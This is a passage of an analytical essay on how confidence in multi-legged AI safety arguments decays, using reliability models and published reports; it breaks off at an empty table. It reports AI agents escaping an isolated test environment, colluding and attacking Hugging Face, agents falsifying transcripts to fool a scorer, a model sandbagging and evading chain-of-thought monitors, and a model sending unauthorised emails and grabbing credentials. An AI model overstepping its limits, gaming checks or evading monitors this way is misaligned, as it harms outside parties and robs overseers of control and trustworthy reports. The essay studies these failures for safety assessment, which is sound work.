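The running example multiplies the whole doubt about one leg by the whole doubt about the next. Bloomfield and Littlewood were more cautious and separated the doubt about a leg's evidence (the *a* of their earlier formula) from the doubt about its assumptions. If both are 10%, a single leg leaves 10% × 90% + 10% = 19% doubt, or 81% confidence.

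Now add a second leg with the same figures, and let *r* be the chance that both legs rest on false assumptions. In that case Bloomfield and Littlewood treat the claim as false. If only one leg's assumptions are true, the assessor has one working leg and a doubt of *a*. If both are true, the assessor could reasonably claim more, but the cautious convention gives credit for only one leg, so the doubt is still *a*. Putting the cases together,

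doubt ≤ *a* × (1 − *r*) + *r*

If the two sets of assumptions are independent, *r* is 10% × 10%, or 1%, and confidence rises from 81% to 89.1%. If they tend to be false together and *r* is 5%, confidence is 85.5%. The largest possible value of *r* is 10%, since both sets can't be false more often than one of them is. At that value they are always true or false together, and confidence is 81%, the same as with one leg.

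Under this bound, a second leg protects against a false assumption but not against weak evidence. Even if *r* were zero, confidence would not exceed 90%, the figure for a single leg with perfect assumptions. Bloomfield and Littlewood also tried a more generous convention, which treats the claim as certain whenever both sets of assumptions are true. This gives 97.2% if the assumptions are independent, but they thought the convention perhaps unrealistically optimistic. Multiplying the two legs' total doubts, as the running example does, gives 96.4%.

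If the required confidence is 90%, the choice of convention therefore determines whether these two legs justify using the system at all. The running example's 13.2 months rests on one of the more generous conventions. If 5% doubt about the evidence remained no matter how many legs held, the argument would expire after 9.8 months. With 10% doubt, it would reach 90% confidence only on its first day.

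A different kind of leg would do better. In another of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, one leg is a logical proof, which leaves no doubt if its assumptions are true. If the two legs' assumptions are independent and each 90% likely to be true, the proof alone gives 90% confidence, the testing leg alone gives 81%, and the two together give 98.1%. But they also report a consensus that nobody can believe the software of even a modestly complex system is perfect.

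The formula can also describe a leg that ages. As the second leg's evidence gets old, *r* grows. If the two sets of assumptions are independent and the second leg's have become as likely to be false as true, *r* is 5% and confidence is 85.5%. Once the second leg gives no support at all, *r* is 10% and confidence is 81%. The assessor is back where the first leg alone had left things, and nowhere near zero. (A leg that somebody refutes is another matter, since the discovery may also cast doubt on the first leg.)

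At 81% confidence, a developer that requires 80% could carry on, but one that requires 85% would have to stop, even though it had lost only one leg of a redundant argument.

A second leg can help even if it establishes less than the first. In workshop slides on "backup" arguments, Strigini (2025) considers an engineer who has a main claim about how rarely accidents will happen and high confidence in a weaker limit that would hold even if the main claim were wrong. The weaker limit reduces the risk at the start, but it stops helping once a long record of operation without surprises rules out the higher accident rates by itself. An AI system that its developer replaces every few months may never build up such a record, so the backup may stay useful for longer.

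### When a supportive leg lowers confidence

Bloomfield and Littlewood's formula treats the doubt about each leg's assumptions as fixed, regardless of the other leg's results. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, let each leg's results change the assessor's view of the other. They used a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities so that learning about one revises the probabilities of the others.

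The claim is again that a protection system's software fails less than once in a thousand demands. One leg is a run of tests without a failure, and the other is a mathematical verification that the program matches its specification. The testing leg depends on a correct oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test response was right, while the verification leg depends on a correct specification. Someone who misunderstood what the system should do when writing the specification may well have made the same mistake in the oracle, so both can be wrong together. The model deliberately uses the worst case for such mistakes, in which a wrong oracle never reports a failure and every program passes verification against a wrong specification.

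In one example, verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and so do 4,602 tests without a failure. Together they leave 0.045, so adding the second leg removes almost two thirds of the doubt. Simply multiplying the two doubts would give 0.014.

Even 0.045 is optimistic. Littlewood and Wright describe errors in the specification and the oracle as positively related in this example, but the probabilities they used imply a negative relation. The specification is wrong with probability 35% and the oracle with probability 50%, yet both are wrong only 10% of the time, compared with 17.5% if the errors were independent. With an equally strong positive relation, their formulas give a doubt of about 0.09. In another of their examples, where the errors do tend to occur together, the doubt is 0.12 after verification, 0.074 after testing and 0.062 after both, so adding verification to testing reduces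 the doubt only slightly.

They also found a case in which adding a second leg lowers confidence. The expert starts out 80% confident. A successful verification alone would raise that to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. Both together would raise it to only 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests multiplies the expert's remaining doubt almost ninetyfold.

This happens because passing verification makes the expert suspect the specification. In the example, the expert believes that fewer than one program in a hundred would pass against a correct specification, while any program would pass against a wrong one. The chance that the specification is wrong is therefore 0.04% after the tests alone but 3.7% after both legs. The expert also believes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, and with a wrong oracle the 10,006 tests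 prove nothing. Littlewood and Wright note that a very long run without failures is also a reason to wonder whether the oracle is missing some, though this effect is smaller.

This is consistent with the rule that a redundant argument is at least as strong as its strongest leg. The assessor has to apply that rule to confidence in each leg after seeing all the evidence, and here the verification has lowered confidence in the testing leg.

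Littlewood and Wright doubted that real experts would hold some of these beliefs, such as the initial near certainty that the specification is correct. Their harsh assumptions may also have contributed to the result. They stress that their results show what might happen, not what will happen when real experts assess real systems. They also searched for the opposite case, in which successful tests lower the confidence gained from a supportive verification, and did not find one.

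Something similar could plausibly happen with AI. If a model behaves perfectly on a test of conduct that nearly every other model fails, an evaluator might reasonably wonder whether it recognised the test. That suspicion would extend to the capability tests, so the excellent result would weaken both legs. The suspicion would remain after the conduct test went out of date, so confidence would not recover.

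### Two legs out of three

Bloomfield and Littlewood analysed only arguments in which one leg would do, and left other structures for later work. One obvious candidate is a rule that at least two of three legs must hold. An assessor might want this rule out of fear that any single leg could be worthless for a reason nobody has noticed. If the legs are independent and confidence in them is *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, then confidence that at least two hold is

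*C* = *c*₁*c*₂ + *c*₁*c*₃ + *c*₂*c*₃ − 2*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃

In the running example, this falls to 90% after about 4.1 months, slightly sooner than the disposition leg would alone. Requiring corroboration almost exactly cancels the benefit of having two more legs, because the corroboration has to come from legs that decay faster. With three equally durable legs, the argument lasts about twice as long under this rule as any one leg would alone.

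Once the developer knows that one leg has lapsed, the argument becomes conjunctive because both remaining legs must hold. Without the safeguard, it falls to 90% at 1.4 months, without the capability limit at 0.8 months, and without the disposition leg at 0.7 months. If the filter broke in the second half of the second month, this argument would therefore end at once, whereas the developer who needed only one leg could continue for another nine months.

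### What defence in depth adds

Defence in depth means putting several barriers between a hazard and the harm it could cause, so that no single failure leads to harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes two ways to argue from such barriers. In a "layered" argument, each layer (data validation, model robustness and human oversight in the paper's example) must meet its own acceptance criteria, and the layers together make the system safe. In a "barrier" argument, human review is a backup in case the automated content filters fail. A developer could describe the same filters and reviewers either way. If the filters fail, the layered argument fails too, but the barrier argument can still rest on human review.

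Regulators can make a redundant argument partly conjunctive by requiring more than one leg. *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK* (Parkes, 2022; COTS means "commercial off-the-shelf") explains that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a "multi-legged approach" to justifying computer-based safety systems. One leg has to show excellence at every stage of production, and the other consists of independent checks that use different methods from those used in production. The 2023 issue of ONR's guide, *Computer Based Safety Systems*, made no technical changes to the previous one. If the independent checks went out of date, the production evidence might still leave an inspector fairly confident that the software was safe, but the operator would no longer meet the expectation, because ONR expects both legs.

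In Bloomfield and Littlewood's two-legged argument, the assessor rejects the claim if either leg counts against it, which reduces the chance of accepting a false claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept the conclusion only when assessors have judged both legs sound, and they reject the idea that someone who dislikes one leg can simply use the other. Yet they calculate confidence by multiplying the doubts, as if either leg would be enough. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis (examining a program's code without running it), they get 99.5% for the two together.

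They then multiply this figure by the assessor's confidence that the legs are diverse enough. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%. The pair scores lower than testing alone because the calculation assigns zero confidence if the legs are not diverse enough. That seems too harsh when each leg supports the same claim by itself. Their own lower limit for two such legs is 95%, however closely the legs are related.

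Under their rule, a known lapse stops the argument until somebody repairs it, however high the confidence figure was. But the repair can be quick. If static analysis lapses, the developer can drop it and argue from testing alone, with 95% confidence and no depth.

A developer that wants to keep both confidence and depth could state them as separate claims with separate expiry dates. In the running example, the claim that at least one leg holds remains valid for 13.2 months, and the claim that at least two hold remains valid for 4.1 months. Between those dates, the developer can still justify using the system but can no longer promise that the system would stay safe if one more leg failed.

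## What happens when the legs fail together?

The redundant argument lasts 13.2 months only if each leg fails independently. Suppose the developer tested its coding assistant's skill, its monitors and the model's conduct on one platform, then found that the platform had been recording the wrong outputs. None of the three legs can support the argument until someone repeats the tests. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one event or false assumption undermines several legs at once. In the running example, a common cause that occurs about once in four years cuts the argument's life from 13.2 months to 5.2.

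### One shock, three legs

The monthly risks of a lapse were 0.1 for the safeguard leg, 0.05 for the capability limit and 0.025 for the disposition leg. Suppose that 0.02 of each comes from a single shock that ends all three. Each leg's total risk stays the same, so each would last exactly as long by itself as before. The remaining risks are 0.08, 0.03 and 0.005, and these are independent. The redundant argument holds if the shock has not happened and at least one leg has survived its own risks:

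*C*(*t*) = e^(−0.02*t*) × [1 − (1 − e^(−0.08*t*)) × (1 − e^(−0.03*t*)) × (1 − e^(−0.005*t*))]

Almost all the doubt after 5.2 months comes from the shock, which has a 9.9% chance of having struck by then, compared with only about a 0.1% chance that three separate lapses have done the same damage.

The conjunctive argument lasts slightly longer than it did when the legs were independent, expiring after 0.78 months instead of 0.60. It fails at the first lapse of any kind, so its monthly risk is 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.03 + 0.005 = 0.135, down from 0.175.

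| Shared part of each leg's monthly risk | Redundant argument expires at | Conjunctive argument expires at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 months | 0.60 months |
| 0.005 | 10.9 months | 0.64 months |
| 0.01 | 8.6 months | 0.68 months |
| 0.02 | 5.2 months | 0.78 months |
| 0.025 | 4.2 months | 0.84 months |

The effects are opposite because a conjunctive argument ends when its first leg lapses and a redundant argument ends when its last leg does. When one shock makes all three legs lapse, there are fewer separate occasions for a first lapse, so a conjunctive argument tends to last longer. A redundant argument tends to end sooner, because one event can do what would otherwise take three unlikely ones. In the bottom row, the shock accounts for all of the disposition leg's risk. That leg can lapse only when the other two do, so a redundant argument lasts no longer than the disposition leg would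 alone.

More legs would hardly help if they were exposed to the same shock. The shock alone brings confidence down to 90% after 5.27 months, so a fourth leg could extend the argument by about two days at most. Halving the risk of the shock without changing the other risks would extend it to 9.9 months.

Common causes matter even more when the required confidence is high. At 99%, three independent legs would last about five months, but the shared shock cuts that to 15 days. The shock's rate of 0.02 is illustrative, like the other rates. To claim five months at 99%, a developer would have to show that no such shock exists or that it happens far less often than once in four years.

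### A refuted leg and an old one

Bloomfield and Littlewood's pair of related legs gave 85.5% confidence, with 10% doubt about each leg's evidence, 10% doubt about each leg's assumptions and a 5% chance that both sets of assumptions were false. If an evaluator then discovers that the first leg's assumptions are false, the chance that the second leg's are also false rises from 10% to 50% (5% ÷ 10%). With 10% doubt about the second leg's evidence, confidence falls to 50% × 90% = 45%.

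The second leg would have given 81% if the developer had never had the first. It would also give 81% if the first had merely become too old to count, because the age of one test is no reason to doubt another. But refuting the first leg can cast doubt on the second. Bloomfield and Littlewood reason that a false assumption suggests the assessors do not understand the system well in general. If their tests do not resemble real operation, they may also have misunderstood the requirements when they wrote the specification for the other leg.

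The original 85.5% was an average of 90% confidence if the first leg's assumptions were true and 45% if they were false, weighted nine to one. The assessor has now discovered that they are false, so dropping to 45% is not an overreaction.

How far confidence falls depends on how closely the legs are related. If their assumptions were independent, confidence after the refutation would be 81%. If they always failed together, it would be zero. Before the refutation, confidence would have been 89.1% in the first case and 81% in the second. An assessor can therefore misjudge the relation between two legs for a long time with only a small error in the confidence estimate, but the error can become large once one leg fails.

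The same thing happens in the example with the shared shock. Suppose the safeguard leg lapses after three months and nobody knows why. A fifth of its risk comes from the shock, so there is a 20% chance that all three legs have lapsed, and confidence in the redundant argument falls to about 80%. It would fall to about 60% if the capability limit had lapsed instead, and to about 20% if the disposition leg had. With independent legs, confidence in these three cases was 99%, 98% and 96%, respectively.

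If investigators then establish that the safeguard lapsed for a reason that doesn't affect the other legs, confidence returns to above 99%. An argument that expired when a leg lapsed can therefore become valid again once somebody has explained the lapse. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has asked for such investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The developer has to work with the lower figure until the investigation is finished.

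### Rising capability

A more capable model can weaken every leg. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) consider a model that might manipulate its developer's employees, for instance by persuading or blackmailing one into giving it more access. Like Clymer and colleagues, they expect developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control arguments, and then on trustworthiness arguments, but they note that new abilities often emerge suddenly. A new model could therefore end the capability-limit leg and weaken the safeguard leg at the same time.

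A gain in situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, would weaken the inability and disposition legs and might weaken the safeguard leg. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that a developer could argue from inability if its model lacked this awareness. They would also draw disposition evidence from "honeypots", staged opportunities to misbehave, which are less reliable if the model recognises the test. The safeguard leg partly depends on staff who resist manipulation, and a model that understands its situation has a better idea of whom to manipulate.

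Greater capability can also make a safeguard inadequate before anyone defeats it. After OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, it required its strictest security for all work involving them. A significant number of training and testing jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to environments that met the new standard. The old safeguards had not changed, but the argument they supported was about weaker models.

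### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A safety argument made before the tests could have had three legs: the agents could not escape the isolated environment, other measures would stop them if they did, and they would not attack a real company. Any one of these, if true, would have been enough. All three were false, and the published accounts suggest that they did not fail together by chance alone.

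Part of the explanation is the purpose of the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company wanted to know what its models were capable of, so it ran them without the full protections around its products. This removed several safeguards and also changed how the models behaved. In later experiments, the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If a developer had taken its disposition evidence from the finished product, the decision that removed the safeguards would also have removed much of that leg.

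The tests also gave the agents strong reasons to look for improper methods. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

The loss of isolation between agents did further damage. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service. About 700 joined the attack, and together they reached milestones that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even running for a long time. A test of one agent would therefore have underestimated what the group could do.

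Misconduct also spread through the same channel. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised an action as unauthorised and paused, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the channel joined the attack soon after it began, though some refused. One broken barrier therefore weakened the evidence about both ability and conduct.

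In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the misbehaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Several conditions did have to coincide, but the purpose of the test made that likely, because measuring maximum ability calls for very hard tasks, long running times and few safeguards. OpenAI also found that cheating, probing of its infrastructure and unauthorised communication had all become more common during training runs that contributed to the main model. Anyone who had multiplied three small probabilities would have greatly underestimated the risk.

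There were warnings. An OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May. A security alert on 27 June led to an investigation, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again by the next day.

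OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand at the time how significant the agents' communication was. In effect, the company treated the lapse as a fault in one safeguard and fixed it. But the same events had also refuted any claim that the agents would stay within their tasks, and repairing the service could not restore that leg of the argument.

A product such as ChatGPT has protections that the tests lacked, so the incident does not show that its safety argument would fail in the same way. METR did not examine how well the safeguards worked or how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of those causes comes largely from OpenAI. The problem is not confined to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was also in a cyber evaluation when it pursued its unsanctioned supply-chain attack, although the similar setting does not establish that the causes were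 the same.

### Shared records, tools and people

METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts to read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. If that model tended to overlook some kind of misconduct, it might both commit it and miss it in the transcripts. METR does not report that this happened, but using a model to help investigate its own conduct links two pieces of evidence that an assessor might otherwise count as separate.

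METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications it detected were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, but METR could not rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records. If a model can alter the main record of a test, that casts doubt on its capability score, the review of its conduct, and any estimate of how often a monitor catches it.

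Bringing in different people helps only if they would make different mistakes. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention safety arguments whose legs use the same evidence and differ only in the team that analyses it. They also cite a study of measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light, which found that physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their results for more than a century, even though the measurements came from a variety of people and laboratories around the world. AI evaluators are a much smaller community, and many of them use the same few models and benchmarks.

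### The loss of readable reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and developers can monitor this text for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the July tests, but the company found that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI has since required such monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

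The same text also helps developers judge what a model is disposed to do. OpenAI used it to look for misconduct in past training runs and to work out how training had encouraged that misconduct. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, the company says this kind of monitoring helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour, and it planned to use the method to catch misbehaviour after Astra's release. A safeguard leg and a disposition leg can therefore both rely on the model's reasoning being readable. Gizmodo mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by OpenAI researchers, that called the method valuable but "fragile".

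OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, eight days after the company's account of the July incident, reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes escaped the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Undetected underperformance weakens a capability-limit leg, missed sabotage weakens a safeguard leg, and less revealing reasoning weakens a disposition leg.

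OpenAI gives reasons not to conclude that all three legs have failed. The evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which the company had told the model to evade. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

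However, monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard tests. The company's own document on the model, as quoted by The Stack, calls this a "substantial decrease". *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes the tests' definition of monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about misbehaviour. The post also predicts that within a year, monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job.

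The fall also makes the improvement in Astra's conduct harder to interpret. Half as many flags means better behaviour only if the monitors would have detected Astra's misconduct as reliably as Sol's. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the decline could be because the monitors missed more misconduct. A common cause would then have made the disposition evidence look stronger while weakening it. An assessor would need evidence that does not depend on the model's reasoning, such as records of its actions. OpenAI itself concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought.

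This common cause could affect several companies. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its computation internally, before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

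### Does more varied evidence always help?

The obvious protection against common causes is more varied evidence. According to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions in 2002. François Claveau later argued that the exceptions might not matter, because in his model they arose only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. But in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier found that in a richer model the thesis can fail even when the sources are probably reliable.

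They distinguish two kinds of variety. Evidence can come from sources that would go wrong for different reasons, and it can concern different consequences of the hypothesis. In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts with a 50% probability of being true, and a single source is 75% likely to be reliable. An unreliable source gives the same answer whatever the truth is, with a one-in-three chance that the answer is favourable. Each consequence holds 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false.

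One favourable report raises confidence in the hypothesis to 79%. A second favourable report from the same source about the same consequence leaves it at 79%, but one about a different consequence lowers it to 67%. In that case the source has now reported two unusual consequences, and bias is the more likely explanation. The probability that the source is biased towards favourable answers rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second. Littlewood and Wright's expert lost confidence after a successful verification for much the same reason.

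Claveau and Grenier still recommend keeping the variety-of-evidence thesis as a rule of thumb with many exceptions. In their model, replacing one shared source with two fully independent ones always strengthens the confirmation. Making the sources only partly independent can weaken it, and so can testing more varied consequences. In the worst case they examined, extra variety helped in about three quarters of the combinations of values they tried. That proportion is not a probability, because the combinations are not equally likely in practice. Some of their results also come from numerical searches rather than proofs.

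The comparison with AI is loose, because the three legs are separate barriers to a harm rather than consequences of one hypothesis. Still, the legs concern very different things, and a developer may examine all of them with the same team, test platform and monitors. A fourth kind of test by that team could add little, or even make the favourable results look suspicious. Repeating the existing tests with evaluators who share none of the team's tools would probably be more useful.

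A developer could also choose legs for their different weaknesses. Bloomfield and Littlewood discuss arguments designed so that the two legs' assumptions are less likely to be false together than if they were independent. If each set of assumptions is 10% likely to be false and both are false only 0.5% of the time, confidence in the two-legged argument is 89.55%, barely more than the 89.1% for independent assumptions. The benefit is much greater if the first leg's assumptions are refuted. The second leg's assumptions would then have only a 5% chance of being false, and confidence would be 85.5%, compared with 45% in the earlier example.

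Removing dangerous knowledge from an AI system's training data supports a capability-limit leg that does not depend on readable reasoning. Physically disconnecting a test machine from the internet works as a safeguard whether or not the model recognises the test. In its technical report, OpenAI likewise recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective. A more capable model would still strain many of these controls at once, so using them reduces the shared risk without removing it.

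Bloomfield and Littlewood note that engineers are rightly suspicious when someone claims that two systems will fail on different occasions. They think the claim might be easier to defend for arguments, if people understand the weaknesses of arguments better than those of designs. But they expect that each leg would then have to rely less on assumptions, and so would need more evidence to support the same confidence. A developer would have to gather that evidence before the model changed again.

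## Which legs do published AI safety arguments depend on?

In the arguments that developers publish, one leg is often a reason for believing another, whereas each leg in the running example supported the safety claim directly. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. The argument depends on two limits to the model's abilities. Anthropic thought the model was too poor at deception to hide bad intentions from its testers, so it gave some weight to the evidence about the model's disposition. It also thought the model was too error-prone to carry out a long plan without making a mistake, so it judged that fairly modest safeguards would be enough.

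If one capability limit supports both of the other legs in this way, the argument in the running example expires after about 1.9 months. That is close to the 2.1 months the capability-limit leg would last alone, and much longer than the safeguard leg's 1.05 months.

### Four claims about sabotage

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. The longest part deals with sabotage, in which a model working inside an organisation uses its access to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. For example, the model might falsify safety research results or plant weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit.

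Anthropic does not call the document a safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which first tried out the format, explains that the term might suggest its writers had met a risk threshold set in advance, when they were only giving their assessment of the risk. The argument therefore has no required confidence level, and the 90% used below comes from the running example.

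The sabotage argument has four main claims:

1. Any model that Anthropic trains by its current methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.
2. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while the safeguards are in place.

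Claims 1 and 2 concern the model's disposition. For the first, Anthropic points out that people had used the previous model, Opus 4.5, widely and in important work without any sign of such goals, and that the new model resembles it. It also considers its training tasks too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. When it had Opus 4.5 rate each task for that danger from 0 to 100, none scored above 18. Its researchers had also found it hard to deliberately produce a model that misbehaves consistently or subtly.

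The assessment behind Claim 2 combined simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings, and monitoring of real use. It found that Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails to finish a task and, in trials inside the company, aggressively acquired login credentials. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness and sees no sign of a hidden goal. Anthropic makes a weaker case against misconduct that appears only in unusual situations, and relies on safeguards to handle whatever misconduct remains.

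Part of the evidence for Claim 3, which is about ability, comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning and 16% when it could not reason in writing. It also got dates wrong and accidentally deleted files, and Anthropic doubts that such an error-prone model could keep up a deception across many tests. The assessment methods also had some record of success. In one exercise, an automated audit identified 7 of 10 models that researchers had instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was quietly doing poor research, which looked like ordinary incompetence.

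The evidence for Claim 4 was already weakening. None of the 16 staff surveyed thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability. On one programming task, it made the code 427 times faster, and a 300-fold speedup was meant to represent 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone" and thought models would very probably cross its next autonomy threshold soon.

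### One capability limit behind two legs

Anthropic thinks that Claims 1 to 3 together make it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 has dangerous goals, though it considers none of them sufficient alone. Cumulative evidence like this normally keeps some of its weight when one part fails. But if Opus 4.6 could hide its goals, a clean assessment would hardly help to tell whether it was well-behaved or a skilled deceiver, because either kind of model would be expected to produce one.

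The safeguards have a similar weakness. Inside Anthropic, an automatic monitor reviewed at least 10% of most users' prompts to the company's coding tool after the fact. People had to review code before it entered shared systems, and other controls protected the weights. Anthropic calls its safeguards against sabotage "relatively modest" and had not tested the automatic monitors from end to end. It considers the safeguards adequate because a model attempting sabotage would have to avoid obvious errors and incriminating thoughts throughout a long plan, and a few detected attempts could get it withdrawn.

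Anthropic acknowledges this dependence, saying that capability limits more often work indirectly, by giving confidence that a simple monitor or assessment would catch bad behaviour. But the dependence is easy to miss in its summary of eight pathways to catastrophe, which has columns for dispositions and monitoring and none for capability limits. Anthropic rates the model's lack of bad intentions as a strong protection on three pathways and a moderate one on five. It rates monitoring as moderate on five and weak on three. Support is weakest for the pathway in which the model runs an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's computers, where the disposition evidence is moderate and the monitoring is weak.

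In the running example, suppose that the argument needs the capability limit and at least one of the other two legs. Then

*C*(*t*) = e^(−0.05*t*) × [1 − (1 − e^(−0.1*t*)) × (1 − e^(−0.025*t*))]

The part before the bracket is the chance that the capability limit still holds, and the bracket is the chance that at least one of the safeguard and disposition legs still holds. After 1.9 months these are about 91% and 99%, so nearly all the doubt comes from the capability limit. Doubling the capability limit's mean lifetime would extend the argument to 3.3 months, while doubling that of either other leg would add only about two days.

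The same three legs lasted 13.2 months when any one of them was enough. Now, if the capability limit lapses, the argument ends that day, even if nobody has beaten a safeguard or seen the model misbehave. If the safeguard lapses early, the argument can continue until 1.4 months have passed.

This reading simplifies Anthropic's argument. Anthropic never says that either the safeguards or the model's good disposition alone would be enough, even with the capability limit in place. For most pathways, it says its prior expectations, alignment findings, safeguards and capability findings are all "load-bearing". If the argument needed all three legs, it would last 0.6 months.

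The structure also varies between pathways. In one, the model damages safety research by repeatedly doing slightly poor work. This takes no elaborate plan, so the limits in Claim 4 help little, and Anthropic relies mainly on Claims 1 to 3. In the running example, the safety argument for this pathway needs both the capability limit and the disposition leg, and it lasts 1.4 months.

### One limit or two?

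Hiding a goal from an assessment and carrying out a long plan are different abilities. If each of the other legs rested on its own independent capability limit, both with the usual 20-month lifetime, the argument would consist of two separate pairs. The safeguard and its limit would have a combined monthly risk of 0.15, and the disposition leg and its limit would have one of 0.075:

*C*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − e^(−0.15*t*)) × (1 − e^(−0.075*t*))

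This falls to 90% after about 3.6 months. The argument lasts longer than it would with one shared limit because a gain in one ability no longer undermines every leg. But the safeguard and disposition legs would together last 8.0 months if neither needed a capability limit.

Anthropic treats the limits separately in its list of events that would put its argument in doubt. One is a new model whose reasoning has improved at least as much as that of frontier models did in three months of early 2025, which could undermine the assessment. Another is a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which could undermine the safeguards. But Claims 3 and 4 both rely on the SHADE-Arena results, and both assume that the model cannot do complex reasoning without writing it down. One new model could easily exceed both limits. If half of each limit's risk were shared, the argument would last 2.7 months. The overlap in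 the evidence makes a figure between 1.9 and 3.6 months more plausible than either extreme.

Some of the disposition evidence doesn't depend on the model being a poor deceiver. Anthropic's observations about its training tasks would still support safety if Opus 4.6 turned out to be able to fool an assessment. Some of the evidence from inside the model might too, since Anthropic thinks it likely, though not certain, that its researchers would have found bad goals that were active in many situations. Suppose this evidence provides an independent reason for safety that has only a 50% chance of holding but doesn't decay. It would still double the argument's life, from 1.9 months to 3.9. A weak reason can do this because it supports the conclusion without depending on the capability limit.

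The evidence that the model is weak also depends on its intentions. Low scores on tests of sabotage show weakness only if the model was trying, and a model with bad intentions might fail deliberately. Anthropic considers this unlikely in mathematics and programming, because it trained the model hard to do well at them. It admits that deliberate failure is harder to rule out on the sabotage tests, so for those it relies on Claim 1, that a model trained in this way probably has no bad goals. But the model's good conduct shows that it has good intentions only if it is weak, so each conclusion depends on the other.

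The reasoning is only partly circular, because the case for Claim 1 rests partly on how Anthropic trains its models. But if the capability evidence provided no support without the disposition leg, the argument would need both, and the running example would expire after 1.4 months.

### The leg that every route needs

A route is a set of legs that would together be enough for the conclusion. The simplified sabotage argument has two routes, one combining the capability limit with the safeguards and the other combining the capability limit with the disposition leg. The argument holds as long as at least one route is intact. A leg that belongs to every route is a single point of failure, so the argument expires no later than the date when confidence in that leg falls to the required level.

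The other legs determine how close the argument comes to lasting until that date. Each argument in the table needs one particular leg and at least one of the other two.

| Leg that every route needs | That leg alone reaches 90% at | The argument reaches 90% at |
|---|---|---|
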